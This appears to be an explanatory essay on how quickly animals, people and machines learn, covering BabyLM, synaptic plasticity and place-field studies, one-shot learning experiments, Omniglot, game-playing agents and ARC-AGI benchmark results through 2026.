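Researchers can run a similar test with language by limiting a model to roughly the number of words a child encounters. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model from scratch on fewer than 100 million words in the main track, or 10 million in a smaller one. Current large models train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The fourth challenge added a track with English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

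One of the main tests, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more probable. Other tests cover knowledge of the world. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores under the 2026 rules for two models trained on the same 100 million words. One learns how to divide words into pieces, and the other is a version of OpenAI's older GPT-2 design.

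| Test | Chance | GPT-2 design | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Properties of familiar things (COMPS) | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of what is where (Entity Tracking) | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |

The new model learned a good deal of grammar and very little else, and even its grammar was well below human level. When Alex Warstadt and colleagues introduced BLiMP in 2020, the majority judgement of a group of people agreed with its answers 96 per cent of the time. After the same correction for guessing as for the pigeons' pictures, the model got about 56 per cent of the pairs right without guessing, compared with more than 90 per cent for the people.

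The organisers of the first challenge reported that its winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Those larger models date from 2023, and the tests favoured grammar, which a model can learn from much less text than it needs for facts or reasoning. The result still shows that much of the usual training data is unnecessary for learning grammar.

Model designs have also improved within the fixed limit on training words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the system that won the language tasks in the 10-million-word track in 2025. The system learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. The challenge ranks entries separately on how closely their behaviour resembles people's, because a model can score well on language tasks without learning as a child does.

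BabyLM matches the number of words a child receives but not the rest of the child's experience. Models in the main tracks get only text, whereas a child hears speech while looking at the things people are talking about, and can ask questions and be understood. The rules also allow ten passes through the text, so a model may process a billion words. If a BabyLM model does worse than a child, it may be because the model lacks sights and conversations, or equally because it learns less well. The models' poor scores on knowledge of the world fit the first explanation but do not rule out the second.

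Some entrants try to restore part of what the text leaves out. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese version of the challenge with a limit of 102 million words. The overall winner trained its model to predict the pronunciation of the characters as well as the text. Children hear words for years before they read any, but Chinese characters often give little indication of how they sound. A single win does not show how much the extra task contributed.

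## What happens in the brain when one event is enough

A chick and a neural network can get the same score on the same test but learn in different ways, so behaviour alone does not show whether animals have a better learning process. Brain recordings can show whether one event changes the connections between cells, and what was in place before the event.

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories in its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and that learning changes the strength of synapses much as training changes the weights of a network. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) argues that this view lacks decisive evidence, partly because synaptic changes do not generally follow the ratio rule for delay and spacing that Harris and Gallistel defend. This objection concerns how much of a memory synapses hold, and does not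 dispute the good evidence that they change when an animal learns.

### Hebbian learning and error-driven updates

In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, Hebbian learning follows this rule:

change in connection = rate × activity of sending cell × activity of receiving cell

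The rule uses only information available at the synapse. According to Meister, just three things can affect a biological synapse: the firing of the sending cell, the voltage of the receiving cell and, in some cases, the level of a chemical that may signal whether the experience was good or bad.

Gradient descent uses far more information. In the earlier example of cats and fur hats, the correction to the fur weight depended on the object's total score, and therefore on the whisker weight too. Meister notes that in a network the size of the cortex, the change in one weight might depend on a billion other variables.

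The extra information makes a difference even in that tiny example. Under the Hebbian rule, both weights rise whenever the network is shown a cat and its "cat" cell is active. A hat leaves them unchanged because the "cat" cell is inactive. However many cats and hats the network is shown, a hat will score half as much as a cat, whereas gradient descent brings the hat's score close to zero. A basic Hebbian learner is therefore weaker in this respect than gradient descent, which engineers already use, so if it learns faster, the speed must come from something else.

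### Ten stimuli and ten actions

Meister uses a small network to show what could make learning so fast. It has ten cells for stimuli and ten for actions. Every stimulus cell connects to every action cell, for 100 connections in total. The network must store ten pairings, each linking one stimulus to one action. During learning it experiences each pairing once, and a connection grows by one unit if the cells at both ends are active.

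If each stimulus and each action activates a single cell of its own, every pairing strengthens one connection and leaves the other 99 unchanged. When a stimulus comes back, the right action cell receives one unit of input and the other nine receive none, so the network recalls all ten pairings perfectly after one exposure to each.

Now suppose that each stimulus and each action activates three of its ten cells. One pairing strengthens nine connections, so ten pairings make 90 changes to only 100 connections, and many connections serve several pairings. If the patterns are random, two stimuli share 0.9 active cells on average, and any given action cell has a 0.3 chance of belonging to another pairing's action. The nine other pairings therefore send each action cell a stray input of

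9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 2.4 units

A correct action cell receives three units from its own pairing on top of this stray input. But that input varies by about 1.7 units either way, so a wrong cell will quite often receive as much as a correct one. Meister's simulation showed extensive confusion between pairings. Psychologists and engineers call this interference. Its severe form, catastrophic forgetting, also affects machines.

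Patterns of three active cells can work as long as they hardly overlap. With 1,000 cells on each side and still only three active, the average stray input falls to 9 × 0.009 × 0.003, or about 0.0002 units. Meister calls a suitable code high-dimensional, meaning it uses many more cells than there are dimensions in the events it represents, and sparse, meaning each cell responds to very few of the events.

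Storing similar experiences in separate sets of cells makes it harder to generalize. If two similar berries each activate their own cell, falling ill after eating one doesn't change the connections of the other's cell, so the animal learns nothing about the second berry. Overlap between patterns causes interference, but it also lets learning spread from one case to similar ones.

Brains appear to build sparse codes. In primates, the number of cells increases at least a hundredfold along the pathway from the eye to the first visual area of the cortex, and a typical cortical cell fires only about once a second. In the zebra finch, each cell in one area that controls singing fires at a single precise moment in the song.

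Some of these codes come from the genome. The retina's circuits, for instance, develop with little or no help from experience, and some of its cells respond mainly to edges and changes. Since a genome cannot encode every object an animal might meet, Meister suggests that the brain also discovers objects by finding which features of a scene appear and disappear together. This process must be slow because it requires many observations.

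A learner that already has the right representation can thus easily store something after one exposure, but that representation has to come from evolution or slow learning. The toy network is a machine, and it stores each pairing after one exposure using a rule much simpler than gradient descent. Whether animals learn slow laboratory tasks by building such representations is mostly untested. Experimenters usually train animals for weeks before recording from the brain, as Meister pointed out in 2022, so they miss the period when the representation would form.

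### Synapses that change after one experience

High-frequency electrical stimulation can strengthen synapses for a long time, an effect called long-term potentiation. For decades researchers believed that learning also strengthens synapses this way, but nobody had shown it in the part of the hippocampus where they had studied the effect most. *Learning induces long-term potentiation in the hippocampus* (2006) tested this with rats that learned in one trial to avoid a place where they had received a shock. The training produced the same chemical changes in the rats' synapses as electrical stimulation and strengthened transmission at some of them. Electrical stimulation after the training strengthened synapses less, which suggests that learning had already used the same mechanism.

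*The search for a hippocampal engram* reports that only 14 of the 44 recording electrodes in trained rats picked up a rise of 10 per cent or more. A memory that uses only a small share of synapses would produce this patchy result, and would also make the effect hard to measure.

In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) used sticky tape instead of shocks. They let mice explore an arena with a piece of the tape on the floor. A mouse soon touched the tape, got stuck and pulled itself free. At least a day later, it returned to the arena, where a new piece of tape was in a different place. On the first visit, 71 per cent of 56 mice touched the tape within 15 seconds, but on the second only 29 per cent did. Mice learned about as well from contacts of under five seconds as from longer ones, and other groups still avoided the tape a month later.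 Mice that encountered non-sticky tape did not change their behaviour.

The researchers also measured connections from the sensory cortex to the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions. A day after the contact, these connections had strengthened in 11 of 23 mice, 10 of which had touched the tape for 20 seconds or less. Mice that stayed stuck longer often learned to avoid the tape without this change, so the brain must have another way to learn from a longer experience.

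Piette and colleagues then disabled the mechanism they suspected, which depends on endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. They deleted a receptor for these chemicals from part of the sensory cortex. After a brief contact, 2 of the 11 mice without the receptor later avoided the tape, compared with 10 of the 16 control mice. The difference disappeared after a second exposure. The mechanism therefore seems to matter particularly for learning from one brief event, although the groups were small.

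A single event for the mouse involved repeated signals at its synapses. In slices of brain tissue, the endocannabinoid mechanism needed about 15 paired signals, one a second, while the more familiar form of strengthening in the same cells needed 100. Both mechanisms require repetition, and a few seconds of struggling with tape leaves time for only a little.

### Place fields that form in a single lap

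Many cells in the hippocampus fire only when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017) observed these fields forming in CA1, one area of the hippocampus. They recorded from inside single cells while mice with their heads held still ran laps on a treadmill. They chose 27 cells that had shown no preference for any place for at least five minutes.

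In seven of the cells, a plateau potential then occurred naturally. This is a large, long-lasting voltage signal in the branches where a cell receives its inputs. The researchers triggered plateaus artificially in the other 20. On later laps, the cells fired near the place where the plateau had occurred. This firing pattern formed after an average of 1.4 laps with natural plateaus or 5.1 laps with artificial ones. In some cells, a single lap was enough.

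Hebb's rule requires the sending cell to repeatedly help make the receiving cell fire, and standard versions work only when the two cells fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. Bittner and colleagues found that the plateau strengthened inputs that arrived seconds before or after it and did not make the cell fire. If the window lasts seconds, a mouse that runs faster should end up with a wider field because it covers more ground in that time, and they observed this. In slices of brain tissue, five pairings roughly tripled the strength of a connection when the input and the plateau coincided. Some strengthening was still detectable when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it.

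This process is called behavioural time scale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). It favours inputs that arrive before the plateau, so on the next lap the cell begins to fire before the mouse reaches the spot where the plateau occurred, which could help the mouse anticipate what is coming.

Later experiments support the idea that such events cause the change. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single CA1 cells at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the cells then represented those places stably. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that similar events gave cells lasting responses to odours, so the process is not limited to space. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal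 representations* reports that the process can also change what a cell stores, by strengthening weak inputs and weakening strong ones. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (September 2026) lists whether behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) operates outside CA1 as an open question.

The event builds a place field from existing inputs. Cells in a neighbouring area, CA3, already fire at particular positions on the track, and the plateau determines which of their connections are strengthened. Many CA1 cells are even active the first time an animal passes through their place fields in a new environment. *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* suggests that they may receive enough suitable input from the start.

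A change in one cell does not mean that the animal has learned in one trial. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, previously silent cells acquired place fields in a single lap, but on average the mouse had already run more than 22 laps. A mechanism that links events only seconds apart also cannot explain taste aversion, in which the illness may come hours after the meal.

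Most of the new fields do not last. In *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (2025), Vaidya, Li and colleagues followed 2,511 cells in ten mice for a week while the mice learned where to find rewards on a treadmill. About 35 per cent of the cells with a place field on the first day had one in a similar position on the second, and about 6 per cent kept it every day through the seventh. The share of active place cells with stable fields nearly tripled after five days of training. As that share rose from day to day, the mice licked more selectively near the rewards.

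At the start of each day, even the stable cells fired weakly or not at all at their old location until BTSP formed the field again, so they had not simply kept their strengthened connections. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that memory in CA1 is largely an increased chance that the same cell will relearn the same thing. If so, one event can start a memory in this area within seconds, but making it last takes repeated experience.

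### New links between familiar things

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded from individual neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They looked for cells that responded to a picture of one subject, such as a relative, but not to a picture of another, such as the Eiffel Tower. Then they showed the patient a composite image of the two, for example the relative at the Eiffel Tower.

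One hippocampal cell fired about 13 times a second when a patient saw a picture of a family member and 3.6 times a second for the Eiffel Tower, which was no higher than its background rate. After the patient had seen a composite picture of the two once, the cell fired 7.6 times a second for the tower alone. Its response to other landmarks did not increase.

Of 613 recordings, 51 came from cells or small groups of cells that responded to a picture at the start, and 21 of these acquired the new association. Of the 562 that had responded to nothing, only 12 began responding to any picture, fewer than expected by chance. New links therefore formed where a representation of the person or place already existed, as Meister's account would predict. But the researchers had chosen the pictures to suit the responsive cells, so the other cells had less opportunity to show a change. Most pairs took a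 few trials rather than one. The session lasted about half an hour, so the recordings do not show how long the links survived.

### A fast store and a slow one

Learning quickly and learning accurately pull in opposite directions. Suppose an animal estimates how often a bush has ripe fruit, and updates the estimate after each visit:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the bush has fruit and 0 if not. With a rate of 1, the animal learns fully from one visit, but its estimate is always just the latest outcome. With a rate of 0.02, one success moves an estimate of 0.5 only to 0.51. But after a few hundred visits to a bush that has fruit 80 per cent of the time, the estimate typically stays within about 0.04 of 0.8.

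The theory of complementary learning systems holds that the brain avoids the trade-off by having two stores. The hippocampus records each episode quickly in a distinct pattern, so similar episodes do not interfere with each other. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly with overlapping patterns and extracts what many episodes have in common. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* describes the hippocampal record as an index to information from the cortex. On that account, even the hippocampus relies on what the neocortex has already learned to represent.

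The slow system needs protection from catastrophic forgetting. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes a speech-recognition network that loses old words when a researcher trains it only on one new word. People can learn a new word quickly and keep the old ones, so they cannot rely on that kind of network alone.

According to the theory, the hippocampus solves this by replaying its records during rest and sleep, so that the cortex receives new episodes mixed with old ones in small steps. Recordings provide some support. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* notes that sequences of place-cell activity from an animal's waking hours recur at a faster speed while it rests. This closely resembles conventional machine training, in which engineers also mix and repeat examples to prevent forgetting. One experience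 for the animal may become many training examples for its cortex, and a count of trials would not include these repetitions.

Researchers have revised the theory since. Tse and colleagues found that when rats already had a suitable schema, a memory formed in one trial could become independent of the hippocampus within two days. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* treats this as compatible with the theory, because new material that fits knowledge already stored in the cortex requires little change and causes little interference. It also suggests that some memories may never fully transfer to the cortex and may depend on the hippocampus for life.

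### How people switch to one-shot learning

A brain that can learn both quickly and slowly must somehow decide when to do each. Lee, O'Doherty and Shimojo (2015), in *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, studied this with 47 people, 20 of them in a brain scanner. Participants played 40 rounds of five trials. In each trial, they saw five abstract pictures one after another and then won or lost money. Over a round, one picture appeared 16 times, another eight times and a third only once. In each round, participants won $10 on four trials and lost $50 on the other. At the end of the round, they rated how likely each picture was to have caused the loss.

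Most people blamed the rare picture after a single pairing if it appeared in the trial that ended in the loss, but not if it appeared in a winning trial. The delay between the picture and the loss made no difference.

Lee and colleagues explain this by causal uncertainty, meaning how unsure a learner is about whether one thing causes another. Their model keeps an estimate of each picture's effect, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then shares out the learning rate among the pictures according to their uncertainty:

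share of picture *i* = exp(τuᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(τuⱼ)

Here *u* is the uncertainty about a picture and τ sets how sharply the model favours the most uncertain one. If three pictures are equally uncertain, each gets a third. If τ is 50 and the uncertainties are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the third picture gets about 99 per cent, and the model learns about it almost at once.

This model fitted people's ratings better than seven standard alternatives, including a rule that attributes the outcome to whatever is new. About 40 per cent of the moments when it predicted one-shot learning involved pictures that were not new.

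In the scans, activity in the hippocampus rose only when the model's learning rate was in its top tenth. A region at the side of the prefrontal cortex tracked causal uncertainty, and at those moments its activity rose and fell with that of the hippocampus. The researchers propose that this region switches the hippocampus on, but the scans show only that the two were active together. Caltech's *Switching On One-Shot Learning in the Brain* reports that, to prove control, the researchers would have to alter the region's activity with brain stimulation. They also defined one-shot learning by the model's learning rate, so the finding depends partly on the model being right.

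Losing money is mild compared with being poisoned, and Lee and colleagues note that taste aversion may use other brain circuits. Participants gave their ratings within a couple of minutes of seeing the pictures, so the experiment did not test lasting memory.

Learning from the single pairing in this experiment depended on much more than that one trial. The common pictures had also appeared before wins, so they were unlikely to have caused the loss, and all participants had been instructed to look for links between pictures and outcomes. Meister similarly argues that a teacher can make a student nearly certain of a card game's rules by explaining them, while a monkey would need months to work them out.

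### Storing an event and generalising from it

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) describes a simulation by Wu and Maass of a network that learns through BTSP. The network has one layer of input cells and one of memory cells. Plateau potentials occur in the memory cells at random times, and the network stores each input pattern after a single presentation. Hebbian connections back to the input layer, also learned in one shot, then restore the whole pattern when part of it is hidden or noisy.

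Restoring a stored pattern from a fragment is useful, but it differs from judging a new case. In Kowadlo and colleagues' giraffe example, a mechanism like this could explain how a child recognises the particular giraffe with the birthmark when it is half hidden behind a tree. To recognise other giraffes, the child also needs a code in which they resemble the first one more than they resemble horses. The simulation does not supply that code, which comes from the slow-learning cortex in the theory of complementary learning systems.

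The division may be less strict than the theory first assumed. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, published in July 2026, points out that people can learn regularities within and between events in minutes, and that the hippocampus seems to take part. Schapiro and colleagues have proposed that the hippocampus contains complementary systems that let it both keep episodes apart and combine them. If they are right, the brain can generalise faster than the slow cortex alone would allow. But a few minutes of experience can include many examples, and adults begin with a cortex that has spent years learning which things are alike.

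## Tests that set people and machines the same new task

Researchers can also give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and count how many examples or actions each needs. The animal in these tests is nearly always an adult human, who has decades of experience, can follow instructions and can put a guess into words before testing it. If people learn the task faster than a machine, that does not show that a rat or a chick would, or whether the people's advantage came from innate structure, experience, language or a better way of learning. Experimenters can begin to separate these explanations only if they also change what one of the learners knows beforehand.

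### A new character from one example

The evidence that people can learn a handwritten character from one example comes from a test called Omniglot, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the best-known task, a participant saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from the same alphabet, so a random guess would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

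| Learner | Errors |
|---|---|
| Program-induction model | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to judge whether two images show the same character | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

The program-induction model treated each character as a short program that drew it by choosing strokes and joining them. Given one image, the model searched for programs that could have produced it, then picked the one of 20 candidates that those programs were most likely to produce. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum supplied the idea that characters consist of strokes. The model learned which strokes are common, and how they usually join, from recordings of people drawing 30 other alphabets.

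The model therefore had a prior built for handwriting, which let it learn from one example. The participants had a similar advantage, since they had been reading and writing for most of their lives. The standard network had learned from images of the same 30 alphabets, but had no information about pens or strokes.

Networks improved quickly after 2015, mostly through meta-learning on many small one-shot problems. Within a few years several had error rates below 5 per cent. Many of these results came from an easier version of the test, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and so looked less alike. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum noted this change in their 2019 review of the field and found much less progress on their other four tasks, such as drawing new examples of a character or inventing one in the style of an alphabet. Researchers still use Omniglot to try out new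 methods, but picking the right character no longer distinguishes people from machines.

### New objects and simple learning rules

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023), Michael Lee and James DiCarlo compared how people and image models improve with practice. Online volunteers learned to tell apart computer-generated objects they had never seen, over 371,000 trials in all. Lee and DiCarlo then tested 2,408 models on the same tasks. Each model passed the images through a fixed stage, often a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. A simple rule then adjusted one final layer as the trials went on.

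Models that used the deeper layers of these networks predicted people's learning surprisingly well, though none accounted for all of the consistent patterns in human behaviour. So, as with Meister's toy network, an adult's quick learning need not involve a sophisticated rule. The result reveals little about how people acquire the representation, which in the models came from the earlier training.

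### Taking knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's speed depends on what they already know. They built a platform game in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

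The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing its layout or the shortest route through it. In another version, they changed how the ladders worked. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
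| Empty space has the same kind of texture as platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Dummy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are missing | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped, but general expectations mattered more. Among the versions with a single change, people did worst when they could not tell which parts of the screen were objects, and nearly as badly when things that looked different behaved the same. In the last version their movements were almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers had to raise the pay because so many people gave up, so 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

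To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game of the same kind to a reinforcement-learning program that had no knowledge of games. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a small prior, or built-in assumption, about visual similarity.

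The smaller game also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap the missing knowledge explains. People took about 3,000 actions to finish it, and about 6,500 when new textures hid the familiar cues. The program took about 4 million either way, so people were about 1,300 times as efficient with the cues and about 600 times as efficient without them. If hiding everything slowed people 11-fold here, as it did in the larger game, they would still be more than 100 times as efficient as the program.

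People still knew that things fall, that the left key moves a figure left and that games have goals, so the remaining gap does not necessarily reflect a better way of learning. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys each raised their average time to about 3 minutes. The program also used one particular method from 2017, and a better one might have closed part of the gap.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it came across hidden prizes on the way.

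### Giving knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the reverse approach, building some of people's assumptions into a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent). EMPA and 300 people played 90 simple grid-based games, with 20 people on each game. All the objects were plain blocks, and their colours varied from person to person so that colour gave no hints.

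EMPA assumes that a game contains kinds of object, that things happen when objects touch, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It ranks many possible descriptions of the game by how well they predict what it has observed. It then plans moves that bring together objects it has not yet observed touching. Once it has a description of how to win, it simulates possible moves and picks a route.

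Tsividis and colleagues scored each player on how many levels it completed and how quickly:

efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A person who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps would have an efficiency of 1 × 0.005, or 0.005. A program that completes two levels in 250,000 steps would have an efficiency of 0.4 × 0.000008, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

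EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and beat people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, an improved version of the network that struggled with Frostbite, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, people and EMPA could finish all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and did not finish the rest within a million.

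EMPA had a good deal of help. Even with only ten kinds of object, its assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, so picking one out takes

log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125 bits

That is a lot to learn in a few hundred actions, but the researchers wrote the games in the same description language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so it could already express most of the rules it needed. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them on a screen.

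Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely, and they leave open whether people inherit such assumptions or learn them. The experiment shows that a learner with strong, suitable assumptions can match people without a vast amount of practice, but not that people use the same assumptions.

Knowledge was useful mainly because EMPA could act on it. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed to win many of the games, about as often as DDQN did. People's priors may help in the same way, by guiding which experiment they try next. If so, each action would be more informative, and counting actions would make people seem to learn more from the same amount of data when they had actually gathered better data.

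EMPA was also less capable than a person in some ways. It lacked the knowledge that games usually have only one way to win, so it sometimes kept exploring after finding one. People can also choose their own goals, such as losing as fast as possible. Lake and colleagues conjectured that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a new goal with little or no extra learning, because the player's internal model of the game can serve any goal. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA's design would make such goals easy to add, but they did not test this.

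### Two hours of Atari

DQN's 924 hours on Frostbite are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do now. Researchers have since developed methods for a test called Atari 100k, which allows a program 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the limit works out at

100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds

or just under two hours. This roughly matches the practice that the professional games tester had before setting the human scores.

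Researchers put the scores for different games on one scale:

normalised score = (program's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)

A program that plays no better than random scores 0 per cent, and one that matches the tester scores 100 per cent. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, had a mean score of about 243 per cent and a median of about 129 per cent. It started each game with random weights and learned partly by planning inside its own model of the game.

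The mean makes this result look better than it is. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scores about 2 points and the tester about 30, so a program that scores 400 gets about 1,400 per cent. That one game adds about 54 percentage points to a mean over 26 games. A game in which the program learns nothing lowers the mean by only about 4 points compared with matching the tester. In Private Eye, a detective game with long searches between rewards, the tester scored about 69,600 and programs of this kind typically score around 100. A few very high scores can offset many failures like this. Extreme scores don't distort the median, but it also doesn't reflect how badly a program does on its worst games.

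People were still ahead on many of the games, especially those that need long exploration before any reward. But since DQN, programs without pretraining had gone from needing hundreds of hours to beating the tester on many games after two hours of play. This matters for the argument about animals because it means a large part of the gap that Lake and colleagues described in 2016 came from a learning process that engineers could improve. The remaining gap is concentrated in games where a person's expectations about keys, doors and goals help most.

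### Puzzles that assume only basic knowledge

The French computer scientist François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, to control for priors directly. Each puzzle has its own rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which that rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which makes this a test of few-shot learning.

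The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, the expectations people have from infancy, such as that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. Chollet reasoned that if a test needs no other knowledge, a learner's score should reflect how efficiently it acquires a new skill.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people on all 800 of the original public puzzles. On average, people solved 76 per cent of the training puzzles and 64 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, prefers to cite the 99 per cent of evaluation puzzles that at least one of about ten people solved. Both evaluation figures are accurate, but the higher one measures a group's combined performance.

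The best models now solve 98.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent of its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's table of results. Some of that success may come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, though the prompt neither gave the key nor mentioned ARC. The foundation thinks developers can also produce millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, leaving the model little to learn during the test.

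Very large amounts of pretraining are not essential, though. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that reached that score after an hour and a half of training from random weights. It trained on only about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the puzzles it had to solve but not their answers. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The network could therefore learn the right prior from a small but very suitable dataset.

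### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. This makes the test more like putting an animal in a new maze, because the player has to act to find anything out. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private. Each game has at least six levels and introduces several rules, which the later levels combine.

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the goal, the rules or what the keys do. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The game waits for the player, so fast reactions do not help.

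The score depends on how many actions the player uses. Thinking, writing notes and running code do not count. For each completed level:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the player used)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. A model gets slightly more than 100 per cent for beating the baseline, up to a cap. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A player that matches the baseline on the first four of six levels and then gets stuck scores

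(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 10 ÷ 21 ≈ 48 per cent

The score for the whole game cannot exceed 100 per cent. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person.

Counting actions is a suitable way to measure sample efficiency, since each action brings one new piece of data, but it leaves out the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55 games in one of the private sets cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game. The people in the foundation's tests received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

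### What the human baseline measures

The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. They played each game once, without preparation, and usually had about 20 minutes for it. The foundation says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) reached the end. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder, so people probably finished them less often.

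The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the group that sets the baseline gets smaller and more skilled as the levels get harder. A model that scores 100 per cent has finished every game at least as efficiently as the typical successful player, which few if any of the testers could have done across all the games. The test is therefore stricter on machines than the phrase "human level" suggests.

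### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

When the test appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent in July, and Claude Opus 5 30 per cent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November.

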